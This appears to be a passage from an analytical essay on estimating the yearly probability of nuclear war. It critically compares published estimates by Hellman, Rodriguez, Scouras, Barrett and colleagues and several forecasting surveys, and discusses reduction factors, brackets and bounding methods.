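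His results also describe an average year of the Cold War. He assigns no risk of general conventional war to the years after 1989, so even by his own account the hazard was different after that. Anyone who uses his 1.3% or 2.1% as a starting hazard today assumes the present is about as dangerous as the average year between 1945 and 1989.

The risk varied widely around that average. Hellman thinks the worst month of 1962 probably contained more than a tenth of all the risk in sixty-six years, or about eighty times the monthly average. He still uses a constant rate for the future, since nobody knows when the next such month will come. That is reasonable for a forecast over a century, but less suitable for a starting hazard, because people usually know whether a grave crisis is under way this year.

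### An average of other people's numbers

Luisa Rodriguez's *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (Rethink Priorities, 2019) combines existing figures to estimate a 1.1% chance per year of any nuclear war and a 0.38% chance per year of one between the United States and Russia. It draws on a historical frequency, three surveys of experts, a study of inadvertent war by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, and predictions from "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in forecasting tournaments.

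| Input | Yearly probability | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| One nuclear war in the 74 years since 1945 | 1.4% | Any nuclear war |
| Survey, 2008: a war killing at least a million people by 2100 | 0.39% | Any nuclear war |
| Survey, 2005: a nuclear attack within five years | 2.09% | Any nuclear war |
| Superforecasters, 2018: a fatal attack by a state before 2021 | 0.40% | Any nuclear war |
| Barrett, Baum and Hostetler: inadvertent war | 0.9% | US and Russia |
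| Survey, 2015: a nuclear exchange within twenty years | 0.24% | US and Russia |
| Superforecasters, 2018: a fatal attack on Russia before 2021 | 0.01% | US and Russia |

Rodriguez gave every input equal weight. The first four figures average 1.07% and the last three average 0.38%. She says formal Bayesian updating would have been better, but she lacked the time for it, and that the results look more precise than they are.

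An equally weighted average gives the largest numbers the most influence. The 0.9% from Barrett and his co-authors, whose range runs from 0.02% to 7%, makes up more than three-quarters of the total for the United States and Russia. Without it, the average would be about 0.13%. On the forum where Rethink Priorities also posted the article, one reader suggested using a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n inputs) because the aim is to get the order of magnitude right. That would lower the two results to 0.8% and 0.13%. The same reader would have trusted the superforecasters most because of their track record, and their figure for the United States and Russia is the lowest.

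The inputs also refer to different events, so their average does not describe any one event. The historical frequency counts the bombing of Japan, which Rodriguez points out happened when no other country could retaliate. The 2005 survey covered any nuclear attack, including terrorism, while the 2008 survey covered wars with at least a million deaths.

A survey about the distant future cannot give a starting hazard by itself. A constant hazard of 0.39% a year until 2100 gives a total probability of about 30%, but so does a hazard that starts at 7% and falls by 20% a year. To convert the experts' answer into a figure for the first year, Rodriguez had to assume how the hazard changes. She acknowledges assuming that each year's risk is independent of the others. Surveys about the next few years depend much less on that assumption.

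### Comparing the published estimates

Scouras lists nine individual estimates. Kennedy's, Bundy's and Hellman's concern nuclear war between states, and the other six concern nuclear terrorism. Four of the terrorism estimates are subjective judgements, ranging from the physicist David Albright's 1% in ten years to Garwin's 20% in a single year. The other two come from quantitative analyses, and they differ as widely as the judgements do. Matthew Bunn calculated a 29% chance of a terrorist bomb within a decade, while John Mueller calculated less than one in a million for each attempt.

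The 2005 survey shows the same spread. Senator Richard Lugar's office asked experts for the probability of an attack with a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world in the next ten years. The seventy-nine replies ran from 0 to 100%. Only eighteen people chose the most common answer, 1% to 9%, and there was an odd second peak at 50% to 59%. Scouras faults the survey for not recording the experts' assumptions and reasoning, and doubts that any one person is an expert on everything the question involves.

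He concludes that all the published estimates are of questionable validity, partly because they differ so widely. If a true value exists, such wide disagreement means that most of the estimates must be far from it, but one could still be close. Most of his list is about terrorists, so much of the spread has no bearing on war between states. The list contains only one yearly figure for war between states, Hellman's.

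Scouras also noticed that intuitive estimates tend to be near 1% or 50%. People may be using 1% to mean "unlikely" and 50% to mean "no idea". If so, several independent estimates of about 1% a year are weaker evidence than they seem.

He had discussed these problems with Hellman since 2008, and Hellman's call for serious studies eventually led Congress to order one. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), the resulting report, includes a history of American analysts' calculations since the 1940s. The analysts worked out how many missiles would survive a surprise attack, how likely a warhead was to destroy a silo and whether each side could verify a treaty. They seldom estimated how any of this changed the probability of war. When NATO decided in 1979 to deploy new missiles in Europe, analysts compared the forces on each side, but the committee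 knows of no assessment of how much the deployment might affect the risk of nuclear war. It also found few, if any, unclassified assessments of this kind for the programmes that secured Soviet weapons in the 1990s. Good estimates may therefore be scarce partly because few people have tried to make them, at least in public.

Near misses in one country are also little guide to the risk in another, as the committee's discussion of a false alarm in Hawaii shows. In January 2018 officials there mistakenly announced a North Korean missile attack. Other sensors showed nothing, the officers responsible quickly admitted their error, and American leaders did not expect North Korea to attack. The committee asks readers to imagine the same alarm in North Korea, which has fewer ways to check a warning, where an officer might be afraid to admit a mistake, and where an American attack could have seemed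 likely at the time. We cannot infer how such an episode would end from counts of American and Soviet false alarms, which Lundgren and others relied on.

In the introduction to the essay collection *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Scouras (2021) allows that nobody may be able to estimate the risk with a useful degree of certainty or consensus. He thinks the attempt could still yield insights for policy.

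### The case against putting a number on it

More people published estimates of the risk of nuclear use after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In March the superforecaster Robert de Neufville put the chance of at least one death from nuclear use by 1 July at 4%. By October some commentators were giving figures of 20% to 25%. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, argued that nuclear strikes are so rare that nobody can calculate their frequency, and that turning such a frequency into a probability is meaningless. Seth Baum, a co-author of de Neufville's who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied that this objection applies only to estimates based on past frequencies, and that a Bayesian can start from a judgement and revise it as information comes in.

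Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*, a commentary written that autumn, agrees with Podvig about frequencies but also rejects Baum's alternative. It argues that Bayesian reasoning may help a person update an opinion, but that there is no way to decide between two people's opinions, such as Kennedy's and Bundy's. It argues that teams of superforecasters do no better, because they need to know how often similar events happen. It quotes Alain Enthoven, an economist at the RAND Corporation, who once told an Air Force general, "I've fought just as many nuclear wars as you have."

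A record without events cannot produce an estimate, but it is strong evidence against a constant hazard of 10% a year, so dismissing frequencies goes too far. The objection to forecasters is better, because one can check their skill on hundreds of ordinary questions but hardly at all on this one. Nobody died from nuclear use by 1 July 2022, which fits a forecast of 4% almost as well as one of 0.04%. It would take about seventy-three forecasts of 4% in a row, each covering a similar period and followed by no attack, to count against the 4% at the usual 95% level, and making them would take more than twenty years.

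Brookings also gives a reason to expect estimates to be too high. Russia gains bargaining power by making nuclear threats in public, while governments often de-escalate in private. Outsiders see the threats but not the restraint, so their estimates tend to rise each time Moscow repeats a threat. This bias is plausible, and it would affect estimates made during a crisis more than those for an average year. But saying that people overestimate the likelihood of nuclear war assumes that a true likelihood exists, and the same commentary denies that anything in the Kremlin acts like a dial that changes the objective probability.

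It instead recommends what it calls a possibilistic approach, in which analysts accept that nuclear war might happen, leave its probability undetermined and work on closing off the pathways to it. They may still say that war is "very" likely or more likely than yesterday. This avoids false precision, but a government with limited time and money can hardly decide which pathways to work on first without some view of which are more probable.

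### Hard to estimate, or no true value?

Some quantities, such as the number of warheads in a secret arsenal, are hard to estimate but have a true value. Anyone who got inside the arsenal could count the warheads. It is less clear that there is a true probability of nuclear war this year.

Some parts of the hazard seem to have a true value that more evidence would help estimate. The United States requires its warheads to have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT if their high explosive detonates at a single point. Engineers may disagree about whether a design meets that standard, but their estimates should converge with more tests. The same should be true of estimates of how often a warning system raises a false alarm.

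The decisions of leaders are different. Historians know far more about 1962 than Kennedy or Bundy did, including about the torpedoes and the battlefield weapons, yet Scouras thinks one could still argue for either man's figure. The better record has not brought the two figures closer together. This is what we would expect if there was no true probability in 1962, though it does not prove that there was none.

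The historical frequency of nuclear war depends on which events and years one counts. From 1945 onward there has been one nuclear war, and since 1949 there has been none between nuclear powers. Counting only years of grave crisis, or only years since the end of the Cold War, would give other frequencies. Each count can be correct, but no fact about the world determines which one gives the probability for this year.

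If there is no true value, the experts in Lugar's survey may have held different but defensible opinions, whereas Scouras assumed that most of them must be wrong. Some opinions would still be hard to defend. Someone who believes the risk is a constant 10% a year has to explain why there has been no nuclear war in the past 77 years, and someone who believes it is one in a billion has to explain why the risk was not much higher during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Nobody can consistently think that full-scale nuclear war is more likely than the use of at least one nuclear weapon.

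The meaning of a bracket depends on whether the hazard has a true value. If it has one, even an unknown one, the bracket is a claim that the value lies inside it, and further research could prove that claim wrong. If it has none, the ends of the bracket are the lowest and highest hazards that a reasonable person could believe in, and research can narrow the bracket only by making some of those beliefs unreasonable. The same formulas give the long-run probability in both cases, but in the second case that probability is an opinion, like the hazard used to calculate it.

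## Why the reduction factor is harder to establish

The absence of war between nuclear powers since 1949 rules out very high hazards, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the hazard is falling. Suppose the annual hazard has been 0.5% throughout in one world, while in another it began at 1% and has fallen by 2% of its value every year. The chance of 77 years without a war is 68.0% in the first world and 67.3% in the second, and a rising hazard can fit the record just as well. Yet if these patterns continue, war is certain eventually in the first world, while the chance of it ever happening in the second, counted from 1949, is only 39%.

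| Hazard since 1949 | Chance of 77 years without war | Hazard today | War in the next 100 years | War ever, from today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% every year | 68% | 0.5% | 39% | 100% |
| 1%, falling by 2% a year | 67% | 0.21% | 8.8% | 10% |
| 0.2%, rising by 2% a year | 70% | 0.92% | 95% | 100% |

The three histories look alike because the chance of a clean record depends almost entirely on the cumulative hazard so far, which is between 0.36 and 0.40 in each. A hazard that starts higher and then falls can give the same total as a lower one that stays constant. More years of peace would eventually distinguish the histories, but the record would have to stay clean until about 2650 before it was twenty times more probable in the second world than in the first.

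The reduction factor also combines three questions that need different evidence: whether the hazard has already fallen, whether a particular measure would lower it, and whether people can keep finding ways to lower it further. Nye's comparison of 1962 with 1963 bears only on the first. Garwin's 5% depends on the third, because it requires the reductions to continue indefinitely.

### Has the hazard fallen?

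It is hard to find a trend in surveys of experts because the surveys covered different events. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) convert the earlier surveys into yearly rates in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. The median was 0.68% in 1997 for the use of nuclear weapons in combat, 2.2% in 2005 for any nuclear attack, 0.45% in 2015 for a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War, and 0.11% in 2022 for one that cuts the world's population by at least a tenth. The figures fall after 2005, but the events also become more extreme.

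The 2022 survey, part of a forecasting tournament, is more useful because it asked the same people about three dates. The twelve experts gave median chances of 1% by 2030, 3.4% by 2050 and 8% by 2100. These imply a yearly hazard of about 0.11% until 2030, 0.12% from 2030 to 2050 and 0.10% for the rest of the century. The answers of the 88 superforecasters imply about 0.06%, 0.07% and 0.04%. Both groups seem to have expected the hazard to fall by around 1% a year after 2030, and not before. If the experts had expected Garwin's 20%, their 1% by 2030 would have grown to only about 1.2% by 2100. The survey is evidence only of what people believed, and some of them may simply have scaled up their first answer.

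Comparing estimates from different sources can suggest a trend that none of the sources reports. In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, forecasters put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%, which they thought similar to the annual risk during the Cold War. Lundgren estimated that the Cold War risk was at least 1.3% a year. Comparing Lundgren's Cold War figure with the forecasters' 2022 figure would make the hazard appear to have fallen by almost three-quarters.

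### Gross's doubling

David Gross thinks the hazard has doubled from 1% to 2% a year. In a 2026 interview with Tia Ghose of Live Science, *'The chances of you living 50 years are very small'*, he said there had been estimates of 1% even after the Cold War, when arms control treaties were in force. He called his 2% "a crude estimate" and said he would like to have a solid one.

The source of the 1% is unclear. In Scientific American's *Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a 'theory of everything'*, Gross credits it to serious experts of the twentieth century but names none. According to Mahabahu, he attributed it to William Perry, a former American defence secretary, in a later talk at Lindau. Scouras lists only one estimate by Perry, and it is for a different event, a 50% chance of nuclear terrorism within a decade.

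Gross cites the loss of the treaties, the war in Ukraine, the bombing of Iran and a near-war between India and Pakistan as reasons for thinking the danger has grown. According to a press release from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings (2026), he also argues from game theory that mutual deterrence can work between two dominant powers but has no stable outcome with three or more. Five states had nuclear weapons by 1964, so this argument can explain a recent rise in danger only if the relevant change is China becoming a third power of comparable size.

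These are good reasons to believe the hazard has risen, but none of them implies that it has doubled. They would fit a rise from 1% to 1.2%, or to 5%, equally well. The historical record can't show whether it doubled either, because thirty years without a war have a 74% chance at 1% a year and a 55% chance at 2%. But if Gross is right, the doubling cancels three years of Garwin's 20% annual cuts, or thirty-four years of 2% cuts.

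The hazard can also change much faster than that. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that an American intelligence assessment from autumn 2022 gave a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson (cited in Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025, *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*).

A fall in the hazard may also have nothing to do with policy. Williams and colleagues asked experts for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, and the median answer was 5%. The median expert also saw a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and would multiply the forecast by 2.3 if it did. If one person held all three views, their forecast would be 11.5% with an invasion and about 2.8% without one, since the two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average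 5%. Seven years without an invasion would therefore cut the forecast by more than 40%, even if governments had done nothing to make war less likely. An analyst who treated that fall as a yearly reduction factor would be assuming that a fall due to luck would continue.

### Estimating what a measure would do

The most detailed public model of how specific measures would change the risk covers one route, a false alarm that leads the United States or Russia to launch. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause an accident. They multiplied the probabilities along each chain of failures, as Hellman had, and then added up the chains. If xᵢ is the yearly number of alarms of type i, and pᵢ₁, pᵢ₂ and so on are the chances that each safeguard fails, the expected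 number of mistaken launches per year is

x₁p₁₁p₁₂… + x₂p₂₁p₂₂… + …

The model's safeguards follow the American warning system. When one set of sensors, such as satellites, indicates a launch, officers hold a conference to investigate. This happened between 43 and 255 times a year from 1977 to 1983. If a second set of sensors, such as radar, seems to confirm the signal, they hold a more serious conference, which happened either twice a year or not at all. They bring in the president only if they are highly confident of an attack, and no false alarm is known to have got that far in the United States. One did in Russia in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket looked like an American missile. In the model, a single unresolved signal can reach the leaders during a crisis.

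Barrett and his co-authors based the chance of a crisis on Hellman's count of events over Cuba, with 2% a year as the most likely value. They had no case to count for the chance that leaders would launch, so they gave every probability equal weight and updated on the alarms that had ended harmlessly. This rule gives an average launch probability of one in three after a single harmless alarm. They concede that the shortcomings of their method may be most obvious at this step.

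A computer then drew values for all the inputs 10,000 times. The median result was 0.9% a year, which Rodriguez used in her average, and the mean was 2%. If leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3%, and the 90% interval shifts from 0.02%–7% to 0.001%–5%.

The model also estimates the effects of two measures. One is to keep missile submarines far enough from the other country's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones, which gives leaders more time to recognise a false alarm. The other, which Podvig suggested, is to take forces off alert part of the time without letting the other side see when.

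| Median annual chance of inadvertent war | No change | One country acts | Both act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines kept at a distance | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Forces off alert half the time | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

These proportional effects vary far less than the hazard. If both countries moved their submarines, the median would fall by about two-thirds in the main version of the model, and by nine-tenths if only crises are dangerous. But the effects vary so little partly because of the model's assumptions. In the model, a false alarm is harmless when forces are off alert, so keeping them off alert half the time has to remove about half the risk. The frequency of crises is also fixed, so neither measure can make a crisis more likely.

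Barrett and colleagues discuss such side effects but do not include them in their model. A country might take advantage of the belief that its submarines are far away and launch a surprise attack from close range. If one side learned to detect when the other's forces were off alert, it might be tempted to strike first.

Another result shows how hard it is to measure a reduction with so little data. Lowering the rate of false alarms in the model reduced the estimated risk by a smaller proportion. A safer warning system produces fewer alarms, which leaves analysts with fewer cases in which the system coped, so the updating rule gives a higher chance that the next alarm will get through. Part of the estimated risk comes from this lack of experience.

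The model includes no reduction factor. It assumes that false-alarm rates have stayed near their 1977–1983 levels, because the American military stopped publishing them in the mid-1980s. It also covers only one route to war. If that route accounted for half the total hazard, cutting the route's hazard by two-thirds would lower the total by one-third.

### Asking experts about policies

Williams and colleagues surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters about nuclear catastrophe by any route. In two surveys a month apart, participants estimated the risk and then the effect of possible policies. The median participant spent nine hours on this and wrote about 4,200 words. The median estimate of the probability of a catastrophe before 2045 was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

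| Policy | Experts' median cut in risk | Superforecasters' median cut | Experts' chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis network linking all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| Reviews of how each state could launch by mistake | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| AI risk assessments | 20% | 7% | 20% |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty | 10% | 5% | 6.5% |
| End of the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% |
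| Treaty against producing material for weapons | 9% | 3% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | not given |

The two groups differ fivefold on the risk, but their median estimates of the whole package's effect are close. This is the best available evidence that people can agree on a reduction without agreeing on the hazard. Individual estimates vary considerably, however. The middle half of the experts' estimates for all six policies ranged from a 31% to an 80% cut, and experts with more years in the field tended to expect less from the policies.

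A conditional forecast can reflect the circumstances in which a policy would be adopted as well as the policy's effect. If all nine nuclear-armed states joined a crisis network, they would probably already be on better terms, and some of the 25% may reflect that. Anyone is also unlikely to find out which forecasts were right, because most of these policies will probably not be adopted, and if one is, nobody will see how the same years would have gone without it. Most of the participants were from the United States and Western Europe, and very few were from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

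The forecasts also don't specify how the effect is spread over time. A 50% cut in the risk up to 2045 could mean that the annual hazard halves at once and then stays level, or that it falls by about 8% every year. If it halves and stays level, a catastrophe is still certain eventually. If it starts at about 0.26%, which corresponds to the experts' 5%, and keeps falling at that rate forever, the probability that a catastrophe ever happens is about 3%.

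### Forecasting escalation step by step

Kwong and colleagues, at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, broke the problem into smaller steps. In 2024 they held three one-day workshops, on North Korea, Russia and China, with a total of thirty-six participants, including nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters. Each workshop considered four hypothetical crises set in 2029, each of which had already killed twenty-five people. Participants estimated the chance that the crisis would lead to a hundred more deaths, then to an alert of the adversary's nuclear forces, its use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and finally a nuclear attack on an American state. They could also account for escalation that skipped steps.

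Multiplying the probabilities of the steps along each route gives the probability of the final attack. For one of the China crises, participants' estimates of this probability differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis started again every second, one participant's numbers would imply an attack on an American state after about eleven seconds, while another's would imply a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Much of this gap makes no practical difference, because one in ten billion and one in a quadrillion both amount to "never", but a difference between one in a hundred thousand and one in ten billion probably reflects a real disagreement. The estimates varied too widely for the organisers to say whether one kind of crisis was more dangerous than another.

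They then calculated how much the chance of the final attack would fall if a given step became 1% less likely. People who disagree completely about the probability of an attack can still get similar results. If every route to the attack passes through a step, making that step 1% less likely cuts the final probability by 1%, whether the step's chance is one in two or one in a million. The rankings were fairly consistent across the workshops, and the last steps ranked as the most valuable to block.

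But the calculation assumes a 1% improvement without showing how to achieve it. The organisers told participants which step mattered most on their own numbers and asked for one practical way to make it less likely. Participants often struggled to find one, especially for the steps after the first nuclear use. Preventing early nuclear alerts looked more feasible. Participants' numbers implied a 40% to 45% chance that an alert would come before the hundred further deaths.

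The typical participant put 70% to 75% of the risk of the final attack on a single route, but participants disagreed about which one, naming between five and eight different routes as the most likely for each crisis. A measure that blocked one of these routes would therefore remove most of the risk according to some participants and hardly any according to others. Because every scenario begins with a crisis under way, the workshops also could not estimate how often crises occur or whether they are becoming rarer.

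### When even the direction is unknown

Analysts disagree about whether some measures would lower or raise the hazard. Scouras thinks this is true of cutting nuclear arsenals. In his account, deterrence works partly because any use of a nuclear weapon might escalate to a holocaust. If smaller arsenals made the worst war less terrible, leaders might be less afraid of starting one. He concludes that we often do not know whether such proposals have "a net positive or negative effect".

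His argument involves both the expected number of deaths and the long-run probability of war, which can move in opposite directions. Suppose a treaty halved the number of people a nuclear war would kill but made war one and a half times as likely. Expected deaths would fall by a quarter, while the long-run probability of war would rise. The treaty would be a setback under a reduction factor based on the chance of any nuclear war. It might be progress under one based on the chance of a war with at least 10 million deaths, if halving the death toll kept enough wars below that threshold.

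Scouras finds similar doubts about other policies. Most specialists believe that having fewer nuclear-armed states leaves fewer ways for a war to start. But British and French weapons give Russia two more governments to worry about if it considers attacking in Europe, and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that the spread of nuclear weapons makes the world safer. In past nuclear crises, the side with the smaller arsenal won less often. That may be a reason to avoid falling behind, but winning a crisis is different from avoiding a war, and a state that expects to win may take more risks.

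He shows only that arms cuts could backfire, and history does not settle whether they would. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, Gross says that treaties have cut the world's arsenals by a factor of seven, from about 70,000 weapons at the end of the Cold War. If his other figures are right, the annual hazard doubled over roughly the same period. The number of weapons would then be a poor measure of the hazard, but this would not show that the cuts raised the hazard, because so much else changed.

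The experts whom Williams and colleagues surveyed were less doubtful about arms control. Twenty-five of them considered a new treaty between Russia and the United States similar to New START, which limited both countries' long-range weapons, and their median estimate was a 20% cut in risk. For five of the six general policies, no participant expected the risk to rise. The exception was ending the president's sole authority, which 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters thought would increase the risk because it could slow the American response in a crisis and weaken deterrence.

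Participants disagreed more about how events would change the risk. If a nuclear weapon went off by accident, 49% of the experts would raise their forecast of a catastrophe, but about 15% of participants would lower it because the shock might push governments to act. Both reactions are plausible, and an accident could raise the hazard for a few weeks and then lower it for years.

### Finding the next cut

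Even a measure that certainly works may work only once. A country that has moved its submarines away from a coast cannot repeat the move the following year. If both countries moved theirs and the risk of inadvertent war fell by two-thirds, that would equal less than five years of the 20% annual cuts in Garwin's schedule. The six policies that Williams and colleagues tested would together equal about three years. To stay on schedule, governments would need a new package as effective as that one every three years, or thirty-two in a century. A 2% annual cut would require only three in a century, which is easier to imagine, though Williams and colleagues consider even the first package very unlikely.

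Later packages may also reduce the hazard by less. If the six policies worked independently, the experts' separate medians would combine to a 65% cut, but their median for the whole package was 50%. This suggests that the experts expected the measures to overlap. For example, a crisis network and better reviews might prevent some of the same mistakes. The superforecasters' answers do not show this pattern, since their separate medians combine to a 36% cut and their median for the package was 42%. If later measures remove less and less, the hazard may level off above zero.

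Governments can also undo earlier cuts. Gross notes that almost all the major nuclear arms agreements of the past fifty years have ended or lapsed. A constant reduction factor doesn't allow for this, since every gain in the model is permanent and the next one builds on it.

Gross told Scientific American that his goal is an annual hazard of 0.1%, which he thought could give us "a few hundred years to solve more of our problems". Getting there from 2% would take thirteen years if the hazard fell by 20% a year, or nearly 150 years if it fell by 2% a year. If the hazard then stayed at 0.1%, the chance of a nuclear war over the next three hundred years would be 26%.

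## Building an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario

Calculating a long-run probability requires values for the starting hazard and the reduction factor, even though nobody can measure either. Analysts usually bracket each input between an optimistic and a pessimistic value, chosen so that they judge the input to lie between the two. The optimistic scenario combines the low hazard with the large yearly cut, and the pessimistic scenario combines the high hazard with a small cut or none.

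### What a bracket claims

A bracket looks like several other kinds of range that have different meanings. A 95% confidence interval, for example, comes from a procedure that captures the true value at least 95% of the time if the statistical model is right. Assuming a constant annual hazard, the absence of nuclear war between nuclear powers since 1949 gives a 95% confidence interval of zero to 3.8% for that hazard, which has no useful lower end.

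A 95% credible interval contains the hazard with 95% probability, given the evidence and a prior. If every annual hazard between 0 and 100% starts with equal weight, the middle 95% after 77 years without a nuclear war runs from 0.03% to 4.6%. The lower end comes from the prior. Switching to the Jeffreys prior, with the same evidence, lowers it roughly fiftyfold, to about 0.0006%.

Logical bounds hold whatever the evidence. A probability cannot exceed 1, and a total risk is at least as large as any of its parts. Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, calls his Cuba chain a lower bound because it covers only part of the risk. Avenhaus and colleagues derive upper and lower limits on the eventual probability from the starting hazard and the reduction factor, so these limits cannot help anyone choose those two inputs.

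An illustrative scenario is not an estimate of the real value. Garwin's calculation was illustrative, so evidence that the true hazard was 2% instead of 1% would not have refuted him.

A bracket is most like a credible interval with no stated probability. Someone who puts the starting hazard between 0.1% and 10% is claiming that it probably lies in that range, but doesn't say how likely that is or whether values near the middle are more likely than values near the ends. The middle also depends on the scale, since it is about 5% on a linear scale and 1% on a logarithmic one.

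### Stricter ways to set limits

The economist Charles Manski developed a more disciplined approach called partial identification. It starts with the range that the data alone establish, then narrows it one assumption at a time, so that readers can see what each assumption contributes. Suppose 70% of a group answer a survey and 40% of those say yes. The share of the whole group who would say yes is at least 28%, if everyone else would have said no, and at most 58%, if everyone else would have said yes. Anyone who wants a narrower range has to justify an assumption about the people who did not answer.

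Without any assumptions, the annual probability of nuclear war could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Assuming that the hazard has been constant since 1949 lowers the upper limit to 3.8%, at the 95% level. Nothing in the record raises the lower limit above 0, so a higher one needs a separate argument.

Ha-Duong, Casman and Morgan (2004), in *A strategy for bounding attributable risk*, take a similar approach to lung cancer. They start from the observed total of deaths, because separate estimates for each cause can add up to more than that total. They then attribute portions of it to smoking, residential radon and asbestos, and infer an upper bound on what is left for all other causes. They call this a "reality check" on estimates for minor risk factors.

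The nuclear record allows a similar rough check. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's 90% interval for inadvertent war between the United States and Russia reaches 7% a year. If that hazard had applied since 1949, the chance of getting to 2026 without a war between them would have been about 0.4%, even if war could only have started inadvertently. The top of the interval is therefore hard to believe as an average for the whole period, though this check can't show whether a value is too low.

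Greenland (2004), in *Bounding Analysis as an Inadequately Specified Methodology*, objects that the lung cancer method is "logically incomplete" and invites misuse. He contrasts it with Monte Carlo and Bayesian assessments, which he treats as logically complete. One danger is that a reader may take the upper bound for a firm limit, even though it depends on uncertain estimates for smoking and radon. The 3.8% for nuclear war has the same weakness, because it depends on a constant hazard and on the conventional cutoff of one in twenty.

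A good lower limit requires evidence about partial failures. In the 2021 chapter *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman gives the example of Concorde, the supersonic airliner. It had no fatal crash until July 2000, when a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank and the leaking fuel caught fire. That one crash gave Concorde a rate of 11.64 losses per million flights, which implies about 86,000 flights. Just before the crash, its clean record was compatible with any rate from zero to about 35 per million. But its tyres had failed fifty-seven times, and six of those failures had penetrated a tank, a rate of about 70 per million flights. If one penetration in fifty led to a crash, the crash rate would be 1.4 per million, worse than the 1.25 for the worst version of the Boeing 737.

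Engineers could have estimated that last fraction from fuel leaks and fires on other aircraft. For nuclear war, the nearest substitutes Hellman can suggest are war games and failures of deterrence before nuclear weapons, such as the outbreak of the First World War. In a 1983 game called Proud Prophet, which used real American war plans, limited nuclear strikes led to an all-out exchange. Such games show escalation is possible, but players who know nobody will die may take risks that real leaders would not.

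### Hellman's argument for 1% a year

Hellman no longer bases his estimate on the Cuba chain. He now tries to fix only the order of magnitude of the annual hazard, that is, the nearest power of ten, because he thinks an estimate with fewer inputs leaves less room for error and unconscious bias. His argument has three steps:

1. A hazard of 10% a year is probably too high, because the world has survived sixty-six years of nuclear deterrence, counted from 1955, without a nuclear war.
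2. A hazard of 0.1% is probably too low, because present policies could then continue for about a thousand years before the destruction of civilization became a significant prospect. One major crisis in sixty-six years suggests fifteen in a thousand years, and at least one of fifteen crises like that of 1962 would probably end in nuclear war.
3. That leaves 1%, which as an order of magnitude covers roughly 0.3% to 3%.

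The first step counts against 10% itself, because at that annual hazard, as Hellman notes, the chance of sixty-six years without a catastrophe is about one in a thousand. He calls such luck rare but not miraculous, and reports that a former senior defence official from the Trump administration would not rule out 10%. At 3% the chance is 13%. Any hazard up to 4.4% passes the usual one-in-twenty test, so the record cannot exclude values a little above his range.

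The thousand years in the second step are a thought experiment. Hellman wants to estimate the risk over the next few decades at most, and he knows that conditions will change long before a thousand years pass. We can instead imagine a thousand worlds like this one, each observed for one year. About fifteen would have a major crisis. If the hazard were 0.1%, about one would have a nuclear war.

The second step has a gap. An annual hazard of 0.1% means a 10% chance of war within a century and a 63% chance within a thousand years. Someone who believes the hazard is 0.1% already thinks at least one of the fifteen crises will probably end in war, so Hellman's observation is not evidence against that belief. To show that 0.1% is too low, he would have to show that the fifteen crises would cause more than one war on average. Each crisis would then need more than about a one-in-fifteen chance of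 ending in nuclear war, unless other routes to war add substantially to the hazard.

The third step requires even more, because excluding 0.1% still leaves values such as 0.15% and 0.2%, which are outside Hellman's range. To exclude everything below 0.3% from major crises alone, the chance of war per crisis would have to be about one in five. The remaining range is also wide in practice. Hellman calculates that a child with a life expectancy of 85 years would have a 25% chance of experiencing a nuclear war if the annual hazard is a third of a percent, and a 92% chance if it is 3%.

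*An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021) is a debate over whether to use numbers at all. Hellman begins with limits that almost anyone would accept. A hazard of 1% a day is too high, because war would be almost certain within a year, and one in a million a year is too low, because deterrence could then last about a million years. He then narrows the range to 0.1% to 10% a year. He expects about ten major crises in a thousand years instead of fifteen, so the chance of war per crisis has to exceed one in ten for major crises alone to put the hazard above 0.1% a year. He also expects a hundred lesser crises, like the one over Taiwan in 1995 and 1996. If each carried a 1% chance of nuclear war, they would add up to 0.1% a year by themselves. But anyone who thinks the Cuban crisis carried only a 1% chance would presumably put the lesser ones well below that.

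Vinton Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, prefers to argue without numbers, partly because people can twist them to support any conclusion. He borrows an image from Hellman, in which a man wearing an explosive vest sits down next to you and explains that the buttons are in Washington and Moscow. You would leave without working out the odds. But leaving has almost no downside, whereas measures against nuclear war can be expensive or backfire, so the size of the risk matters in choosing them. Cerf is right that the ends of a bracket can be manipulated, but Hellman's bracket is at least explicit enough for a critic to find the number its lower end depends on.

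### How dangerous was the Cuban missile crisis?

That number is the chance that a crisis like the one in 1962 ends in nuclear war, and people who lived through that crisis disagreed about it. Kennedy put it at between one in three and even, and Bundy at one in a hundred. Hellman also records that Douglas Dillon, a member of the committee that advised Kennedy, said "we didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange", while Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, remembered thinking that he might not live out the week.

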